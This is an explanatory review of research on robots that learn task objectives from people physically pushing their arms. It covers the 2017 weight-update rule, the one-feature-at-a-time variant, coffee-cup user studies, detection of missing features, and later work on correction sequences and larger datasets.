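They presented the method in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper to which Bajcsy and Losey contributed equally. A second conference paper, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2018), deals with pushes that change more than the person intended. The journal article *Physical Interaction as Communication*, posted in 2021 and printed in 2022, combines the two and gives the fullest account.

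### An objective that only the person knows

The objective is a list of weights, one for each feature of the task. A feature is something the robot can measure, such as how close a cup is to the table, scaled from 0 to 1. The robot should maximise

reward = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … − λ × (person's force)²

where λ is a positive constant. The last term counts the person's effort as a cost, so the robot can't do well by leaving the work to them.

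The person knows the right weights, and the robot has only an estimate. A push is evidence that some weight is wrong, because nobody would need to push if the estimate were right. The researchers assume that people choose pushes that tend to increase the reward, though not perfectly. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions in which part of the situation is hidden. Solving it exactly would give the robot's best response to every push, but the computation takes far too long for a robot that has to react while someone is holding its arm.

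In a footnote, the researchers call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning the most general form of the problem. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a robot observes someone's behaviour and works out which reward would explain it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a two-player game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows how to calculate it. They proposed the game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people value.

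The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach, and good teaching can differ from doing the task well. In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.51 to the person and a staple 0.49, so a person working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that took this as a preference for paperclips would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person made one of each instead, they would give up 0.02, but a robot that inferred that the items had similar value would make 50 of each, worth 50.

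The method for physical corrections leaves out this kind of teaching. It treats a push as an attempt to improve the path, and the robot never acts to learn more about the weights. These simplifications make the calculation fast enough to run during the task.

### From a push to new weights

The robot starts by planning the path with the highest reward under its current weights, and follows it under impedance control. When someone pushes, the robot uses trajectory deformation to estimate the path that the person intended. Next it adds up each feature along the two paths and changes the weights:

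new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of robot's path)

It then plans a whole new path with the new weights, and the cycle repeats for as long as the person pushes.

The update rule follows from two assumptions. One is that the intended path scores higher than the robot's path under the true weights, and that weights which make this gap larger are more plausible. By itself this would favour enormous weights, so the researchers also assume that the true weights are probably close to the starting ones. With a single feature whose total differs by d between the paths, the best estimate of the weight w is the one that maximises

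w × d − (w − starting weight)² / 2α

This expression peaks at w = starting weight + α × d, which is the update rule. A small α therefore keeps the robot's weights closer to their starting values.

The researchers point out that their method uses nearly the same arithmetic as two earlier ones, coactive learning and maximum margin planning. The earlier methods improve the robot's next attempt at a task, whereas theirs changes the rest of the current attempt.

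The planner always replans from the start of the task, even though the robot has already covered part of the path. If it replanned from wherever the person had pushed the arm, the desired position would always match the actual one and the arm would never push back. The person couldn't feel what the robot was planning or tell whether it needed another correction.

A push on an arm with seven joints rarely changes just one thing. Someone who pushes a cup lower may also tilt it, and the rule above will adjust the weight for tilt as well. The 2018 paper's answer was to update only one feature per correction, the one that changed most. (The researchers derived a more careful test, which asks how the best path would change if each weight changed, but it was too slow to run during the task.)

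Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0 to keeping the cup near the table and 0.5 to keeping it upright, with α = 0.5. A push produces a feature difference of 0.4 for the table and −0.1 for the cup's angle. Updating both weights gives 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the table and 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 for the angle, so the robot now gives slightly less weight to keeping the cup upright. Updating only the table weight gives 0.2 and 0.5. This is better if the tilt was an accident, but a person who meant to change the angle would have to push again. Which feature the robot updates also depends on how the designer scales the features, because the rule compares their changes directly.

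### Simulated corrections

The researchers first tested the method on a simulated point that carried coffee across a flat world. They compared it with a slower, more complete calculation that tracks the probability of each possible set of weights. They measured regret, which is how far the robot's path fell short of the best path for the person. When the simulated person behaved as the method assumes, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast method and 0.55 for the slower one. So these shortcuts added little regret, at least in a problem with only two possible weights. Neither method has the robot act to gather information, so the test doesn't measure how much the robot loses by not doing so.

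In another simulation, the person wanted the robot to stop carrying coffee over a laptop. With learning, the robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections, while trajectory deformation needed more. The journal article's chart and conclusion both show that learning also took the person less effort. One sentence in the article has it taking more, which is almost certainly a slip.

In the last simulation, the two update rules worked equally well when the simulated person corrected the robot perfectly. The researchers then simulated a noisy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while trying to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 timesteps when it updated all the weights and 3.56, about a third fewer, when it updated one. But the researchers had built in the sort of side effect that the one-feature rule is designed to filter out,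 and real people might make other mistakes.

### The coffee-cup studies

Both user studies took place at Berkeley with a seven-joint JACO2 arm carrying a cup. In the first, ten people corrected a robot that tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They did each task twice with a robot that learned from their pushes and twice with one that used plain impedance control. Learning significantly reduced the force they applied, the time they spent pushing and the error in the feature they had to correct (p < 0.0001 for all three).

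Participants also rated the robots. The table shows averages on a seven-point scale on which higher is better.

| Rating | Impedance control | Learning | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Needed little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
| Responded without surprises | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

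The learning robot was no more predictable than the other robot. One participant wrote that a hard enough push would sometimes make it "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. This makes sense because the robot can replan its whole path after a push, and the person can't see the weights that led to the new plan.

These differences are large, but impedance control was a weak baseline because every task began with the wrong objective. Trajectory deformation would have been a more informative comparison, but the researchers made that comparison only in simulation. The task error measure also covered only the feature that needed changing, so it would not have reflected any harm to the rest of the motion.

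The second study tested the two update rules with twelve people. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights significantly closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule did better at leaving the cup's angle alone but worse at correcting its height. One possible reason is that a push meant to lower the cup sometimes tilted it more than it lowered it, in which case the robot would have discarded the information about height.

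With the one-feature rule, the robot changed its weights in the wrong direction less often in both tasks. Participants thought it updated more correctly and left them fewer mistakes to undo. But they didn't push for less time or with less force, and they felt no more successful at teaching. They also knew which rule the robot was using, which could have influenced their ratings. The one-feature rule seems to help the robot learn more accurately what people want when several things are wrong, but this study gives no evidence that it saves people work.

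### When the robot lacks the right feature

In all of these experiments, the robot already had the two or three features it needed. A household robot might lack a feature for something its owner cares about. If someone pushes a cup away from their body and the robot has no feature for distance from people, it can only explain the push with the features it has, and it may learn something false about the table.

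Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, gave the robot a way to notice when a correction doesn't fit any objective it can represent. Their model uses a number, β, for how closely the person's actions fit a given objective. At β = 0 the person seems to act at random, and at a very large β they act almost perfectly. Most methods fix β in advance, but theirs estimates it from each correction. If the push looks random under every possible set of weights, the robot changes its weights very little.

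They tested this with twelve people correcting a cup's height or angle. Estimating β significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature that people were trying to correct (p = 0.001), but made no significant difference when the robot had it. Participants also noticed less unintended learning, although they didn't rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task.

The estimate can still be wrong when features are related. In a separate test, people showed the robot how to keep a cup away from their body. Some of their movements also happened to avoid a laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted it to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more as robots get richer sets of features, because one of them will usually fit a single push fairly well. Tracking uncertainty about the weights, as Losey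 and O'Malley did in a 2018 follow-up, doesn't solve this problem either, because the weights cover only the features the robot already has, and the right one may be missing.

A robot that detects a missing feature still has to learn it. Bobu, Dragan and others later developed Feature Expansive Reward Learning, in which a person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach the robot to avoid a laptop, for example, the person would start with the arm above the laptop and move it away. A neural network then learns the feature from several of these traces.

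Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that a physical correction can still be ambiguous. Moving an arm away from a laptop may also move it away from a cup beside the laptop. They suggest that the person move the laptop instead, while the robot's motion stays the same. In their simulation of this case, none of the models they tried could learn from movements of the arm that the laptop was the problem. When the laptop moved, one model learned roughly the right feature, but others marked too wide an area as bad or failed to connect it with the laptop at all. The researchers generated the traces themselves and have not yet studied which kind of correction people would naturally choose.

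### Corrections that depend on each other

The original method treats each correction as separate evidence. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021), Li, Canberk and colleagues, including Losey, show how this can go wrong. Two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person can handle only one arm at a time, so they push the first arm away from the water, which squeezes the bag, and then move the second arm to relieve the pressure. A robot that considers the first push alone may infer that the person wants the groceries squeezed.

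Their method scores the whole sequence of corrections so far by adding up the reward of the path after each correction, giving less weight to earlier ones, and subtracting a penalty for the person's effort. It then compares this score with the best score that a person with a given objective could have achieved. Finding that best score is slow, so the computer calculates it in advance for a sample of possible objectives.

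Li and colleagues tested the method with people in an online navigation task and on a real robot. Users conveyed their objective better with it than with a method that treated each correction separately or one that used only the final path. This is good evidence against assuming that corrections are independent in tasks with several linked problems. When the only problem is that a cup is too high, the simpler rule may be enough, and it doesn't need the advance calculation.

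*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) combines corrections with full demonstrations and choices between alternatives. The robot learns a reward model, a function that scores its behaviour, without prior information about the task. This removes the biggest restriction in the 2017 method, that a designer had to list the relevant features.

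### Real preferences and larger samples

In both studies, the Berkeley researchers decided which objective was correct and showed participants the path to teach. Giving everyone the same target made success measurable. The studies therefore tested whether people could teach the robot an objective they had been given. At home, people may not have a precise preference, or may change their minds halfway through. Bobu and colleagues also set the objective for their participants, so their study doesn't test these cases either.

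The samples were also small. None of the participants had used the robot before, but all ten in the first study and eleven of the twelve in the second had technical backgrounds. People with such backgrounds may be unusually good at guessing what an algorithm needs from them.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used a much larger set of 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm as it moved objects. They learned from both the timing and the content of the corrections. One of their assumptions was that, before the correction, the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse. Models based on this assumption were good at predicting when someone would intervene, with an average error of just under a second. Comparing the corrected motion with the robot's original plan worked well for inferring the goal.

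The study also tested the weighted sum used in the 2017 method. Wang and Fitzgerald compared it with a small neural network, which can combine features in more complex ways, by measuring how far each model's estimate was from the true goal. With the comparison of corrected and planned motion, the average error score was 1.57 for the weighted sum and 0.07 for the network. A weighted sum may still work for a cup's height and angle, but it fit these data poorly.

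The model that used both timing and corrections worked about as well on people whose corrections it hadn't seen in training. The Berkeley studies were too small to test this properly. But Wang and Fitzgerald analysed recorded corrections and haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so they don't yet know whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.
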